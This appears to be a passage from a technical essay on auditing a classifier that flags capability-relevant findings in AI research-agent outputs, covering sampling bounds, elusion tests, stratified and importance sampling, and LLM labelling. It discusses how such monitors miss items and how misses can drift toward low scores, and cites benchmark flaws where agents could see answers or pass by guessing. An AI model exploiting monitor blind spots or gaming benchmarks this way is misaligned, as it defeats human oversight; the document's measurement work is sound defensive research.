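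Rivest wanted a formula that would work on a pocket calculator. He was thinking about elections. Take a county with 400 precincts and a winning margin of 1%, and suppose a cheat wouldn't dare to change more than a fifth of the votes in any one precinct. The cheat would then have to tamper with at least 10 precincts to change the result. The rule of three says that officials should check 3 × 400 ÷ 10 = 120 precincts, but this allows them to draw the same precinct more than once. In 120 such draws they would visit only about 104 different precincts, and the repeat visits would tell them nothing, so Rivest proposes checking 104. In general, the number to check is

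*n* = *U*(1 − exp(−3/*b*)).

The exact answer for the county is 103. Rivest found that the formula overshot by at most 4 on every list of up to 5,000 items. It fell short by one in a few cases, all with a single bad item.

An organisation that has already read its sample can rearrange the formula to get the bound, *b* = −3 ÷ ln(1 − *n*/*U*). With *n* = 300 and *U* = 9,600, this again gives about 94.

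The correction changes the bound substantially only when the auditors read a large part of the list, and here they read just 3%. If they read 4,800 of the 9,600 and found nothing, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 6 missed findings. The exact bound is 4, because each missed finding has an even chance of being in the unread half, and five would all be there only 3% of the time.

Because the randomness comes from the draw, the bound holds however the misses came about, provided that nobody could predict which outputs the auditors would read. It therefore applies to a flagger's misses, which are usually accidental, as well as to Rivest's bad precincts, which are the work of somebody trying to avoid detection.

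### When the auditors find something

Now suppose one of the 300 outputs contains a capability-relevant finding. Scaling one in 300 up to all 9,600 unflagged outputs gives a best guess of 32 missed findings and a false-negative rate of 32 ÷ 132, or 24%.

The bound follows the same reasoning as before. It is the share *p* at which a sample would contain one find or none only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* + *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) = 0.05.

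The first term is the chance of finding no misses in the sample, and the second is the chance of finding exactly one, which could be in any of the *n* positions. For *n* = 300, the solution is *p* = 1.57%, or about 150 missed findings, and the false-negative rate could be as high as 60%.

With *k* finds, the left-hand side has a term for every number from 0 to *k*. The result is the *Clopper-Pearson bound*, which a spreadsheet computes as BETA.INV(0.95, *k* + 1, *n* − *k*). Many calculators instead return a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end and so has a higher upper limit. For the sample of 300 with no finds, that limit would be about 115 missed findings rather than 94, so an audit report should state which kind of limit it uses.

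| Finds in 300 | Best guess of missed findings | Best guess of false-negative rate | Upper bound on missed findings | Upper bound on false-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 94 | 48% |
| 1 | 32 | 24% | 149 | 60% |
| 2 | 64 | 39% | 198 | 66% |
| 3 | 96 | 49% | 244 | 71% |

All of these bounds include the finite-list correction. They assume that the 100 confirmed findings are correct and complete.

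In the running example, the filter actually misses 25 findings, a false-negative rate of 20%. If the organisation repeated the audit many times, about 45% of the samples would contain no missed findings, 37% would contain one and 18% two or more. No sample of 300 can give a best guess of 20%, because the possible values jump from 0% to 24%. The best guesses also slightly overstate recall, averaging 84% when it is really 80%. Webber shows the same bias in a harder case, where he samples 100 documents that a search retrieved and 100 that it did not, and the recall estimates average 31% when the true value is 25%.

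Webber also notes that intervals from exact methods tend to contain the true rate more often than their stated confidence level, because counts are whole numbers. He prefers an approximate method that starts from a mild assumption about the rate and updates it with the sample. Its intervals contain the true rate about as often as stated, when averaged over many situations. Used for a one-sided bound after 300 clean reads, this method would give an upper limit of about 60 missed findings instead of 94. The lower limit is appealing, but the method doesn't guarantee the stated confidence in each individual case. If the flagger had missed 70 findings, 11% of audits would find nothing and give a bound that was too low. An organisation that is deciding what to release should probably accept the wider bound.

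### Sampling noise in a medical example

Cronin and Vickers simulated 5,000 patients, so they knew in advance which ones had the disease. A tenth had it, and every patient was given a test score. Of the 2,500 patients who scored below the median, 99 (4.0%) had the disease. Cronin and Vickers then let chance decide, five separate times, which of the 5,000 patients received the definitive examination.

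| Replication | Low scorers examined | Of these, with the disease | Share | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2 | 4.0% | 12.1% |
| 2 | 64 | 4 | 6.3% | 13.7% |
| 3 | 40 | 2 | 5.0% | 14.9% |
| 4 | 61 | 0 | 0.0% | 4.8% |
| 5 | 65 | 3 | 4.6% | 11.5% |

That 4.0% is an elusion rate. The estimates range from 0% to 6.3%, although the patients and the test stayed the same. The last column gives Clopper-Pearson bounds calculated from the replications' counts. These bounds are above the true value in every replication, but only barely in the fourth. They are a rough guide here because the method assumes a simple random sample, and patients with higher scores were more likely to be examined, even among the low scorers.

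Real studies also use samples of this size. Cronin and Vickers discuss a 2004 paper by Dannecker and colleagues on a self-administered swab test for cervical cancer. Of 435 women, 122 had the definitive examination, and the paper reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% with no measure of uncertainty. None of the examined women with a negative swab had the disease, but if one had, the estimate would have been 70%.

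### The elusion test in court

Lawyers call this kind of audit an *elusion test*, because it looks for documents that eluded the search. The party that holds the documents usually runs the test. That party samples the *null set*, meaning everything its search or reviewers rejected, and hands over any relevant documents it finds.

In its *Order Establishing Production Protocol for Electronically Stored Information* (2018), the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois explains why a court might insist on a random sample. The City of Rockford was suing Mallinckrodt over the price of its drug Acthar, and both sides had agreed to search millions of documents by keyword. Mallinckrodt proposed that the two sides discuss any category of documents the plaintiffs came to believe was missing. The plaintiffs wanted a random sample of the documents that no keyword had matched.

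The judge sided with the plaintiffs. He wrote that any search will miss something, and that sampling the null set can show how much. Mallinckrodt objected that this would be expensive but offered no evidence, and the stakes were high. Its own proposal was weak because it relied on the plaintiffs to suspect a gap in documents they had never seen. An organisation that checks unflagged outputs only after somebody raises a concern has much the same problem.

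The plaintiffs had asked for a sample with "a confidence level of 95% and a margin of error of 2%", which works out at about 2,400 documents for a large collection. The 2% applies to the worst case, in which half the documents are relevant. When relevant documents are rare, the same sample gives a tighter bound. Finding none among 2,400 would put the rate below about 0.13%. Computing the bound from the number of relevant documents found is better than quoting the margin used for planning.

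The main objection to elusion tests is that a low elusion rate can occur alongside poor recall. Favro says that parties may agree to stop searching if the rate falls below a benchmark such as 2%, but that they may want to continue when relevant documents are rare. In the running example, a 2% elusion rate would mean 192 missed findings, two thirds of everything the flagger was supposed to catch.

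ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, by Lilith Bat-Leah, who works for an e-discovery company, compares two reviews of 150,000 documents. Each leaves 100,000 unread, and each elusion test finds 5 relevant documents in a sample of 383 unread ones, so reviewers have missed between about 400 and 3,000 relevant documents. This result is reassuring if they have already found 30,000 relevant documents, which puts recall between 91% and 99%, but not if they have found only 4,000, which puts it between 57% and 91%.

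Favro also doubted the elusion result because Deal Genius ran another keyword search on the null set after the test and found 28 documents, all relevant and none in the sample. But the sample covered only 0.4% of the null set, so it had an 89% chance of missing all 28. Finding them is also consistent with an estimate of several hundred missed documents. Favro had better reason to order Deal Genius to review the results of a different search, which had matched only 18 new documents. Random sampling is good for estimating how many documents a search missed, but it takes much less work to find some of them with a targeted search.

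Some courts no longer accept an elusion test alone. ACEDS reports that in April 2025, a judge in a lawsuit over insulin prices ordered a defendant to sample the documents that its reviewers had read as well as the ones they hadn't. A hypothetical example in the ACEDS article shows how much this can matter. A company has found 250,000 relevant documents, and an elusion sample suggests that it missed 80,000, so recall seems to be 76%. Samples of the documents that reviewers read then show that they wrongly rejected 300,000 relevant ones and wrongly accepted 25,000 irrelevant ones, and recall drops to 37%. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) lists disputes of this sort from 2018 to 2025, and finds that federal courts haven't described a successful search in enough detail for litigants to measure their own against it.

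### Whether the elusion test saves any reading

Dimm argues in *eRecall* that estimating recall with an elusion test takes at least as much review effort as measuring recall directly, even though a sample of a few hundred documents can estimate the elusion rate to within about a percentage point.

The direct way to estimate recall is to draw documents at random from the whole collection until the sample contains enough relevant ones, then count how many of those the search had found. In Dimm's *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing* (2017), the standard is about 400 relevant documents, which gives recall to within five percentage points. If 1% of the collection is relevant, reviewers have to read about 40,000 documents to find that many.

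The eRecall method is meant to avoid this by computing recall as 1 − (missed documents ÷ all relevant documents). It estimates the missed documents from a sample of the null set and the total from a sample of the collection. Some advocates of such ratio methods thought 385 documents in each sample would be enough. But when 1% of documents are relevant, a sample of 385 from the whole collection contains about four relevant ones, and a sample from the null set contains fewer still. Both estimates are therefore imprecise, and their ratio is even less precise. Dimm cites a simulation by Grossman and Cormack in which such estimates were off by 25 points or more. The precision of a recall estimate depends on how many *relevant* documents the samples contain, and sampling from the null set doesn't increase that number.

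An organisation that reviews every flagged output knows the number of confirmed findings, *C*, and has to estimate only the number of misses. *Introducing “ei-Recall”* (2015), from the lawyers' blog e-Discovery Team, uses this to calculate a range for recall. The low end is *C* divided by the sum of *C* and the upper limit on misses, and the high end uses the lower limit instead. The false-negative bounds for the 300-output sample come from the same calculation, because the false-negative rate is one minus recall.

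Knowing *C* helps less than one might expect, however. Let *R* be the recall, *T* the number of capability-relevant outputs in the whole batch, and *n* the number of unflagged outputs that auditors read. For reasonably large samples, the variance of the estimated recall is about

*R*(1 − *R*)*U* ÷ (*nT*) with the direct method, and
*R*²(1 − *R*)*U* ÷ (*nT*) when *C* is known.

The second expression is *R* times the first. At a recall of 80%, auditors can therefore get the same precision from a sample four fifths as large. With a poorer flagger, at a recall of 30%, the sample can be less than a third of the size. In the running example with 300 reads, the formulas give a typical error of about 18 percentage points, compared with 20 for the direct method, though both figures are only approximate because there are so few finds. The example cannot meet Dimm's standard of 400 relevant documents,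 because the whole batch contains only 125.

Some people have proposed using a smaller sample and approving the search only if the sample contains no relevant documents. Dimm calculates that this accept-on-zero test needs about 12 ÷ (base rate) documents to guard against a recall below 70%, compared with 400 ÷ (base rate) for the direct method. At a base rate of 1.25%, that is about 1,000 outputs instead of 32,000. But the test usually rejects good searches. It is more likely to reject a search than accept it unless recall is above 94%, and it would reject the flagger in the example, which has a recall of 80%, more than nine times in ten.

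An organisation that fails the test will be tempted to draw another sample, which would undermine the guarantee. If a flagger has missed 94 findings, a sample of 300 will contain none of them 5% of the time, but with three attempts the chance of at least one such sample rises to 14%. Dimm points out that the test also depends heavily on borderline cases, since one doubtful document can turn a failure into a pass. Reporting the upper bound whatever the auditors find avoids a pass-or-fail verdict, though counting one doubtful output as a finding still raises the bound from 94 missed findings to about 150.

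Dimm proposes sampling the whole collection in stages. To test for a recall of about 75%, reviewers first sample until they have found 25 relevant documents. They accept the search if it had caught at least 24 of them and reject it if it had caught 14 or fewer. Otherwise they continue sampling until they have 50, and so on up to 400. Dimm chose the cut-offs so that checking repeatedly doesn't increase the risk of error. This works well when relevant documents are fairly common, but if only 1.25% of outputs were relevant, reviewers would have to read about 2,000 for the first stage alone.

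## Sampling more heavily where misses are likelier

A simple random sample of 300 unflagged outputs contains, on average, fewer than one of the 25 missed findings in the running example. Auditors can often do better by using the flagger's scores. Most classifiers give each item a score and flag whatever scores above a threshold. If a flagger outputs only yes or no, its developers can usually make it output a score too. An output that scored just below the threshold is more likely to contain a finding than one that scored close to zero, so auditors can read a larger share of the higher-scoring unflagged outputs and then correct the estimate for the uneven sampling.

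Sampling more heavily where misses are likelier usually uncovers more of them and gives a better estimate. But auditors then read fewer of the other unflagged outputs, so the upper bound on missed findings tends to be higher.

### Why a uniform sample finds so little

Auditors estimating recall from a uniform sample have to read more outputs when findings are rarer. Based on a formula in *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020), a standard error of five percentage points would take about 5,100 labels in the running example, and ten times as many if findings were ten times rarer.

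YouTube has the same difficulty when it estimates how many videos break each of its rules. Liu, in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, says that an estimate with a relative error of at most 20% requires roughly 100 violating videos, and that a uniform sample usually contains none for the rarer rules. At the example's elusion rate of 0.26%, auditors would have to read about 38,400 unflagged outputs to find 100 misses, but there are only 9,600.

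### Two groups of unflagged outputs

Suppose the organisation splits the 9,600 unflagged outputs by score. The *near group* is the 600 outputs that scored just below the threshold, and the *far group* is the other 9,000. Each group is a *stratum*, meaning the organisation draws a separate random sample from it, at its own rate. Auditors read 200 outputs from the near group and 100 from the far group. The near-group sample contains seven capability-relevant findings, and the far-group sample contains none.

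If the organisation treated these 300 as a simple random sample, it would calculate 7 ÷ 300 × 9,600 = 224 missed findings, about nine times too many. Instead it has to give each output a *sampling weight*, which is one divided by that output's chance of selection. An output in the near group had a chance of 200 in 600, so its weight is 3. One in the far group had a chance of 100 in 9,000, so its weight is 90. The estimate adds up the weights of the finds:

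7 × 3 + 0 × 90 = 21 missed findings.

With 100 confirmed findings among the flagged outputs, the estimated false-negative rate is 21 ÷ 121, or 17%. The true rate in the example is 20%.

Statisticians call this sum the *Horvitz-Thompson estimator*. If *π*ᵢ is the chance of selecting output *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if that output contains a finding and 0 if it doesn't, then the estimated number of missed findings is the sum of *y*ᵢ ÷ *π*ᵢ over the outputs that auditors read. The estimate is correct on average because a finding with a one-in-90 chance of selection adds 90 to the total one time in 90 and nothing otherwise, which averages to 1. This works only if every output that could contain a finding has some chance of selection. If the organisation skips the far group altogether, no weighting can account for the findings in it.

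Suppose 21 of the 25 missed findings are in the near group and 4 are in the far group. The estimate from a simple random sample of 300 would then have a typical error (the standard deviation over repeated audits) of about 28 missed findings. Reading 200 from the near group and 100 from the far group instead cuts this to about 20, and auditors find an average of 7 misses rather than 0.8. Developers can then examine those misses to see what the flagger overlooked.

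The remaining error comes mostly from the far group. In 96% of audits, the sample from that group would contain none of its four findings, and the estimate would be around 21. In nearly all the others, the sample would contain one, which would add 90 to the estimate.

### What the far group does to the bound

Finding no misses in 100 of the far group's 9,000 outputs is weak evidence about the rest. The group could still contain about 264 missed findings, by the same calculation as for a simple random sample with no finds. Adding the 21 from the near group would bring the total to 285 and the false-negative rate to 74%.

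A strict bound also has to allow for sampling error in the near group. A simple way is to set a limit for each group that fails at most 2.5% of the time, then add the two limits. That allows about 38 missed findings in the near group and 324 in the far group, for a false-negative rate of up to 78%. More refined methods would lower this somewhat, but not below the bound for the far group alone. The stratified audit gives a better estimate than a simple random sample of the same size, but its upper bound is higher. The simple random sample's upper bound is 94 missed findings if auditors find none, and 244 if they find three.

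The organisation could get a much lower upper bound by assuming that the far group contains no missed findings. Seven finds in a sample of 200 from the 600 near outputs are consistent with up to about 35 missed findings there, so the false-negative rate would be at most 26%. In this example the assumption is slightly wrong, because the far group contains four missed findings, but the bound of 35 still holds. The organisation can't know that it holds without reading many more of the far outputs, and the audit would be assuming that the flagger is right about 94% of the pile instead of testing it.

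This assumption is easy to make by accident. The textbook formula for a stratified standard error estimates each group's uncertainty from the finds in that group, so a group with no finds appears to have no uncertainty. In the example, the formula gives a standard error of about 6 and a 95% interval of roughly 9 to 33 missed findings, but the true standard error is about 20. In Liu's simulation with 1,000 reviews, the standard error was also too small, by 40% on average, when the low-risk group contained no violations. Sampling by score makes this error more common because it takes reads away from low-risk groups, which are the most likely to have no finds.

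In another of Liu's simulations, with five strata, intervals based on the normal distribution performed poorly with fewer than about 100,000 reviews. YouTube had better results with the *stratified Wilson interval*, which in effect adds a few imaginary results to each stratum so that no stratum's result is treated as certain. For a decision about releasing research, the strict bound above is probably safer because it doesn't rely on an approximation.

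Adding more strata doesn't solve this. If the organisation split the far group into three equal parts, read 33 outputs from each, found nothing and added the three separate bounds, the total would be nearly 780 instead of 264. Liu repeats a common recommendation to use no more than six or seven strata, and suggests merging those with no finds.

### How to divide the reads

In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman published a rule for dividing a fixed number of reads between strata. The typical error is smallest when the number of reads in each stratum is proportional to

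*U*ₕ × √(*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)),

where *U*ₕ is the number of outputs in stratum *h* and *p*ₕ is the share of them that contain a finding. The rule favours strata that are large, and strata where the answer varies from one output to the next.

For the near group this is 600 × √(0.035 × 0.965), or about 110, and for the far group 9,000 × √(0.00044 × 0.99956), or about 190. These add up to 300, so they are also the numbers of outputs to read. The far group gets most of the reads even though it contains only 4 of the 25 findings, because a single finding there changes the estimate so much.

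| Design, with 300 reads | Near group | Far group | Average finds | Typical error | Misses still possible in the far group after no finds there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 19 | about 281 | 0.8 | 28 | about 94 |
| Strata, in proportion to size | 19 | 281 | 0.8 | 27 | 94 |
| Neyman allocation | 110 | 190 | 3.9 | 17 | 139 |
| The split used above | 200 | 100 | 7.0 | 20 | 264 |

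Dividing the unflagged outputs into strata barely improves the estimate by itself. Reading the near group at a higher rate does improve it, but raising that rate beyond a certain point no longer helps the estimate and continues to worsen the bound.

Neyman's rule requires the rates that the audit is meant to estimate. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, consider the rule generally infeasible because estimating the variance within each stratum would itself take many labels. An organisation that audits regularly can use the rates from earlier rounds. For a first audit it has to guess, and it should guess high for the far group, because the rule would assign that group no reads if the guessed rate were zero.

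An organisation that can't review every flagged output must also decide how to divide its reviews between flagged and unflagged outputs. Shang, Langlois and colleagues (2023), in *Precision/Recall on Imbalanced Test Data*, studied this problem for Yahoo Mail, which sorts emails into categories such as travel and invoices. Reading flagged emails at a higher rate always improved the estimate of precision, but it improved the estimate of recall only up to a point. Beyond that, the recall estimate slowly got worse because fewer reads were left for unflagged emails. For one classifier with a recall of about 67%, they calculated that reviewers needed to read 307 flagged and 4,410 unflagged emails to estimate recall to within five percentage points. With this optimal split, a flagged email was only 1.5 times as likely to be selected as an unflagged one.

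### Giving each output its own chance

Strata treat every output in a group alike. *Importance sampling* gives each output its own chance of selection. Let *q*ᵢ be the probability that a single draw picks output *i*, with these probabilities adding up to one. After *n* draws, the estimated number of missed findings is

(1/*n*) × the sum of *y*ᵢ ÷ *q*ᵢ over the outputs drawn.

The best *q*ᵢ depends on *g*ᵢ, the probability that output *i* contains a finding. The variance of the estimate depends on the *q*ᵢ only through the sum of *g*ᵢ ÷ *q*ᵢ over the whole pile, which is smallest when *q*ᵢ is proportional to √*g*ᵢ. So an output that is 100 times as likely to contain a finding should get ten times the chance of selection. In the example, an output in the near group is 79 times as likely to contain a finding as one in the far group, so it should get about nine times the chance, which agrees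 with Neyman's rule.

A flagger's score is rarely a true probability. Liu explains that developers often add extra positive examples to a classifier's training data, which inflates its scores, so YouTube estimates *g* from earlier samples. One method fits a smooth curve to past results and extends it down to the low scores. Another divides the scores into ranges and uses the rate of finds in each. If past samples contained no finds in the lowest range, the second method sets that range's rate to zero and nobody reads anything there again, so a mistake there could last indefinitely.

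To prevent this, Liu recommends *defensive importance sampling*, which mixes the score-based probabilities with uniform ones:

*q*ᵢ = *λ* ÷ *U* + (1 − *λ*) × (the score-based probability).

Here *U* is the number of unflagged outputs and *λ* is usually between 0.1 and 0.5. No output's weight can then exceed 1/*λ* times its weight in a simple random sample. With 300 reads of the 9,600 outputs and *λ* = 0.5, the largest possible weight is 64, and half the draws amount to a simple random sample.

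Missing reviews can also distort the result. If auditors start with the highest scores and run out of time, most of the unread outputs will have low scores. To correct for this, Liu estimates the rate of findings in each score group from the outputs auditors read, then weights each group's rate by the group's size. This removes the bias as long as, within a group, outputs with findings are no more likely to go unread than the others. That may not hold if auditors put off long and difficult outputs.

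### Measured savings

At YouTube, sampling by score more than tripled the number of violating videos in the sample and made the interval over 30% narrower, about the same improvement as doubling the number of reviews in a uniform sample. Precision improved less than the number of finds did because finds in high-scoring groups carry small weights, so each adds less information about the total than a find in a uniform sample would.

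Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, who work at Amazon, combine the two methods. They divide the items into strata, allocate reads to each stratum in proportion to its size, and use importance sampling within it. They tested this on six labelled datasets by drawing hundreds of samples from each and comparing the mean squared error with that of simple random sampling. A figure of 2 in this table means that simple random sampling would need about twice as many labels to reach the same mean squared error.

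| Data | Error rate | Labels | Strata alone | Importance sampling alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Proprietary | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit default | 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |

The savings are largest where errors are rare, which is encouraging for this kind of audit. In the breast cancer data, the scores predicted errors poorly, and importance sampling alone did slightly worse than simple random sampling, but adding strata fixed the problem.

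An audit for misses will probably gain less than these experiments did. They count every classifier error, including false alarms. Many errors occur where a classifier is unsure, so its scores help to locate them, but misses with very low scores are harder to find. The table also shows representative settings from a larger grid, whereas an organisation must choose its settings before it has any labels. In the running example, Neyman's allocation would match the precision of a random sample 2.8 times as large, and the split of 200 and 100 would match one about twice as large. All of these figures describe the error of the estimate, not the upper bound.

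Auditors can also read in batches and adjust each output's chance of being drawn after each batch. Marchant and Rubinstein designed a method for this and tested it on seven data sets by estimating the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. After 2,000 labels, it had the lowest error, or tied for it, on six of them. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tried an adaptive method on the handwritten digits with 100 labels, and it did as well as random sampling with 10.3 times as many labels, compared with 9.0 times for their own method. Auditors who work in batches need to keep careful records, because each output's weight depends on the chances used when the computer drew it.

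### Fourteen catches and six misses

The closest published counterpart to this kind of audit is a study of scanners for AI agent transcripts. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, wanted to find faults in the tests that developers use to measure AI agents. A scanner was a language model, either GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, which read the record of an agent's attempt at a task and scored it from 0 to 3 for one type of flaw. A score of 2 or more counted as a flag. There were four types:

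- *Ground truth access*: the agent could see the answer, or something that gave it away.
- *Tool failure*: software or a website that the agent needed didn't work.
- *Guessing vulnerability*: the agent could pass by guessing.
- *Answer-format ambiguity*: the task didn't say how to write the answer. One task expected "blue" and rejected "light blue".

After they finished developing the scanners, the researchers ran them on a separate test set, and human graders then scored a sample of those transcripts on the same scale. To estimate a scanner's sensitivity, the researchers wanted about 100 verified examples of each flaw. If the true sensitivity were 85%, that would be enough to estimate it to within 8.5 percentage points. If a flaw appeared in one transcript out of ten, graders would have to read about 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts to find 100 examples.

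The researchers divided the transcripts by benchmark and by whether the scanner had flagged them, and aimed to have graders read 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark. They still found well under 100 verified examples of each issue, with 62 for ground truth access, 20 for answer-format ambiguity, 19 for guessing and 10 for tool failure. Reading more flagged transcripts helps only if the flags are usually right. Graders confirmed 14 of the 38 transcripts that GPT-5.4 had flagged in the answer-format sample, and 9 of 55 for tool failure.

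These are the results for GPT-5.4, with the graders' labels taken as correct:

| Flaw | Caught | Missed | Sensitivity in the sample | Weighted sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth access | 52 | 10 | 84% | 70% | 58–84% |
| Answer-format ambiguity | 14 | 6 | 70% | 25% | 13–51% |
| Guessing vulnerability | 18 | 1 | 95% | 93% | 80–100% |
| Tool failure | 9 | 1 | 90% | 74% | 42–100% |

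For answer-format ambiguity, weighting lowers the estimated share of flaws the scanner catches from 70% (14 of 20) to 25%. The scanner read 895 transcripts, and the published rates imply that it flagged only about 38, so graders read nearly all of the flagged ones and each has a weight of about 1. They read 125 of the roughly 857 others, which gives each of these a weight of about 7. The 14 catches therefore stand for about 14 transcripts and the 6 misses for about 42, and 14 ÷ (14 + 42) is 25%.

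The interval is wide because it depends almost entirely on those six misses. Finding six in the sample is consistent with an expected number anywhere from about 2 to 13. Each sampled miss represents seven transcripts, so this range puts the sensitivity between about 13% and 48%, which is close to the published interval.

Weighting can also change which scanner looks better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 12 of the same 20 flaws, two fewer than GPT-5.4, but its weighted sensitivity was higher, at 45%. An organisation that relied on the raw counts would have chosen GPT-5.4, which apparently misses more flaws.

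Benchmark flaws are quite different from capability-relevant findings, so the sensitivities don't carry over, but the same arithmetic applies. A single miss in the far group would change the estimate more in the running example, because each output there has a weight of 90 instead of 7. If auditors had found one, the estimate would have risen from 21 missed findings to 111, and the false-negative rate from 17% to 53%.

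### A miss that hardly counted

Weighting can also make a filter look better. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Counting the Uncounted*, estimated how many police crash reports in Texas mention a pregnancy. A keyword search picked out 6,840 of about five million reports, and a model called Jev gave each one a probability that somebody in the crash was pregnant. Reports above 0.5 counted as positive. Human coders checked the model on a sample from three probability bands, reading most heavily in the middle band, where the model was unsure.

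| Jev's probability | Reports | Drawn for checking | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 or less | 1,467 | 25 | 58.7 |
| Between 0.30 and 0.95 | 292 | 60 | 4.9 |
| Above 0.95 | 5,081 | 100 | 50.8 |

The coders confirmed 146 pregnancies the model had caught and found one it had missed, so its sensitivity in the sample was 99.3%. The miss was in the middle band and had a weight of 4.9, while most of the catches had a weight of about 50, so the weighted sensitivity was higher, at 99.9%. If the miss had been in the lowest band, the weighted sensitivity would have been 98.9%.

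Rafe and Das give a 95% interval for sensitivity of 99.7% to 100%, which looks too narrow. They calculated it by *bootstrapping*, or resampling the labels they already had, which can never put a miss into a band where coders found none. If coders read 25 of the lowest band's 1,467 reports and found no misses, that band could still contain up to about 164 missed pregnancies, which would lower the sensitivity to 97%. Rafe and Das noticed the same problem with specificity, where coders had found no errors at all, and corrected for it there.

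Even so, the model's true sensitivity is probably close to their estimate, because most of the reports it rejected were easy to rule out. They had matched only everyday words such as "expecting", as in a driver expecting traffic to stop. Few research outputs would be as easy to rule out.

### When the flagger is confidently wrong

This approach relies on misses being more common among outputs with higher scores. A flagger that fails to detect that some technique is capability-relevant may give every output that uses it a score near zero. Suppose the example's split were reversed, with 4 of the 25 missed findings in the near group and 21 in the far group. Auditors who read 200 outputs from the near group and 100 from the far group would find nothing in the far group 79% of the time. In those cases they would typically estimate about four missed findings and a false-negative rate of 4%, when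 the true rate is 20%. Overall, the typical error would be 43 missed findings, compared with 28 for a simple random sample, so the organisation would have done better to ignore the scores.

The estimator is still correct on average, but only because the other 21% of audits would produce estimates of 90 or more. That helps little if an organisation runs only one audit. The upper bound is still valid, since it allowed for 264 missed findings in the far group, well above 21.

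Scores can also become less reliable over time. Liu notes that people who upload forbidden videos may learn which ones the classifier overlooks, so violations shift towards low scores and past samples mislead reviewers about which scores to check. YouTube can limit this by giving more weight to recent data. A shift in the techniques that research agents favour could have the same effect, even though the agents presumably aren't trying to get past the flagger.

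One precaution is to build strata from something other than the score, such as the research topic or the kind of output. If the flagger tends to miss new training algorithms, sampling from a stratum of outputs that change the training code might reveal this. A more dependable precaution is to reserve a fixed share of the reads for a simple random sample of the whole pile, as defensive importance sampling does.

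Rafe and Das faced an extreme version of this when they checked the reports that their keyword search had passed over. Jev screened a random sample of 499,306 of these and flagged 45. Coders checked 42 of the 45 and confirmed 14, which scales up to about 148 missed pregnancies across the whole state. To find out whether Jev had also missed any, coders read every unflagged report it had scored at 0.10 or above and samples of those just below, 1,446 in all. None clearly described a pregnancy.

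Jev had given the remaining 456,920 reports its lowest possible score. Because their scores were identical, Rafe and Das wrote, there was "no gradient to sample along". A random sample would not have helped much either, since even if they had read 1,000 reports and found no pregnancies, there could still have been about 1,400 missed pregnancies. Instead, they searched all of these reports for 27 further terms, such as "prenatal" and "midwife". Two reports matched, and neither described a pregnancy.

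The search is reassuring because there are a limited number of ways to write that somebody is pregnant. An organisation could search its far group for the names of known training techniques in the same way, and might well find some misses. But a new technique may not have a name yet, so a search that finds nothing would be much weaker evidence that no capability-relevant findings were missed than it was for pregnancies.

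## Using a second model to read the unflagged outputs

An organisation could have a second model read all 9,600 unflagged outputs, much as Rafe and Das did with some crash reports that matched no keyword. The organisation would give the model the auditors' definition and have people check part of its work. This can find misses that a random sample of 300 would probably not contain. But the second model will miss some findings too, and only a human audit can show how many.

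Suppose the second model marks 80% of the findings that the flagger missed, and wrongly marks 1% of the outputs that contain no finding. It then marks 20 of the 25 missed findings and 96 of the other 9,575 outputs, or 116 in all.

### Reading everything the second model marks

If auditors read all 116 outputs and confirm the 20 missed findings, the flagger's false-negative rate is at least 20 ÷ 120, or 17%. This minimum doesn't depend on the second model's accuracy, provided the auditors are right. A random sample of 116 outputs would contain only 0.3 missed findings on average.

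These reads set no upper limit, because nobody has read the 9,484 outputs that neither model marked. Auditors have to sample those at random. If they have time for 300 reads altogether, 184 are left for this. Should they find nothing, about 150 more missed findings could still remain, which would bring the total to 170 and the false-negative rate to 63%. That is a weak bound, slightly worse than the one from a simple random sample of 300 with one find. The best guess improves a good deal, however. Its typical error is about 16 missed findings, compared with 28 for the simple random sample. (Each of the 184 has a sampling weight of about 52, and each of the 116 a weight of 1.)

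Using the second model's own count, corrected for errors, could save even more human work. Researchers have studied such corrections closely in the past two years, mostly for language models that grade other models' answers.

### Why false positives dominate when findings are rare

Without a correction, the organisation would report 116 missed findings instead of 25, and a false-negative rate of 54% instead of 20%, because the second model misses 5 of the 25 findings and wrongly flags 96 other outputs.

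Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest deals with this. Every day, Pinterest estimates what share of views went to posts that break a given rule. It draws a random sample weighted towards widely seen and risky posts, which contains 6 to 11 times as many violations as a sample weighted by views alone. A language model then labels the sample. Write *s* for the model's sensitivity and *f* for its false-positive rate, the chance that it marks an item that breaks no rule. If the true rate is *θ*, the model will measure

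*sθ* + *f*(1 − *θ*).

If the true rate is 0.1%, a model with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% gives a measured rate of 0.19%, nearly double the truth, and about half of the posts it marks break no rule. For a true rate *θ*, sensitivity *s* and false-positive rate *f*, the relative error is *f*/*θ* − (1 − *s* + *f*). Poor sensitivity can at worst reduce the measured rate to zero, but *f*/*θ* grows without limit as violations become rarer. Pinterest therefore writes its instructions mainly to keep false positives down, while holding sensitivity above a set level. It also treats a sudden rise in the measured rate as suspect until experts have checked the posts that contributed most to it.

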